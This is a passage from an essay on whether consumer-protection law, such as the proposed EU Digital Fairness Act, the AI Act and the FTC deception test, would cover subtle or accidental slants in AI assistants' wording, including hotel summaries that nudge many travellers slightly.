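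It isn't clear whether the wording of an assistant's reply is part of its "interface", and deciding to have an operation is only sometimes an economic decision. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether the proposal would protect people well when they deal with AI agents.

The Digital Fairness Act was still a proposal on 23 November, when Duball (2026) reported on the European Commission's plans in *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates*. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must both agree to it, and it would apply only 12 months after coming into force, so it can't bind anyone before December 2027.

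### A right not to be manipulated

Sunstein proposed a right not to be manipulated in 2025. He describes manipulation as trickery that doesn't respect people's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice. Because a broad legal right would be vague, he wants the law to start with the worst cases, such as companies that take people's money without their real agreement.

Version C might violate this right, but version A probably doesn't, because trickery suggests that somebody intends it. Legislators could broaden the right to cover careless influence, just as people's right not to be run over protects them from careless drivers as well as murderous ones. That would stretch the word "manipulation", and a separate right to a fair presentation of the facts would be clearer. Either way, a law that starts with the worst cases would take a long time to cover one true sentence about survival.

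### Small effects on many people

If an accidental slant in hotel summaries led ten million travellers to pay $8 more each, they would lose $80 million in total. The AI Act wouldn't apply, because the European Commission says the effects on individuals must be "material and significant in each case". Trivial losses don't become significant because many people suffer them, although the number of people affected can make an already serious harm more serious.

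The FTC's test suits this example better because it requires no minimum loss. It is weaker when a slant misleads very few of the people who see it. If a slant misleads only one traveller in 200, that is still 50,000 people, but the FTC could consider them an insignificant share of the audience. The EU directive has a similar weakness because its test is based on the average consumer, whom such a slant might not affect at all.

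Lawmakers have good reason for these limits, because without them regulators could fine a company over almost any sentence that influenced a few people. But when an assistant has many users, testing it costs little per user, which strengthens each user's moral claim to that testing. None of these laws imposes a general duty to look for small slants.

The law can also be stricter than morality. A lab might test its summaries thoroughly, miss an unusual slant and mislead a significant minority of travellers. Nobody was careless, so on the moral view the lab wronged no one, but being careful isn't a defence under the FTC's three-part test. This seems reasonable if the FTC only orders the lab to correct the summaries, because travellers need accurate ones whether or not anyone was at fault, but a heavy fine would be harder to justify.
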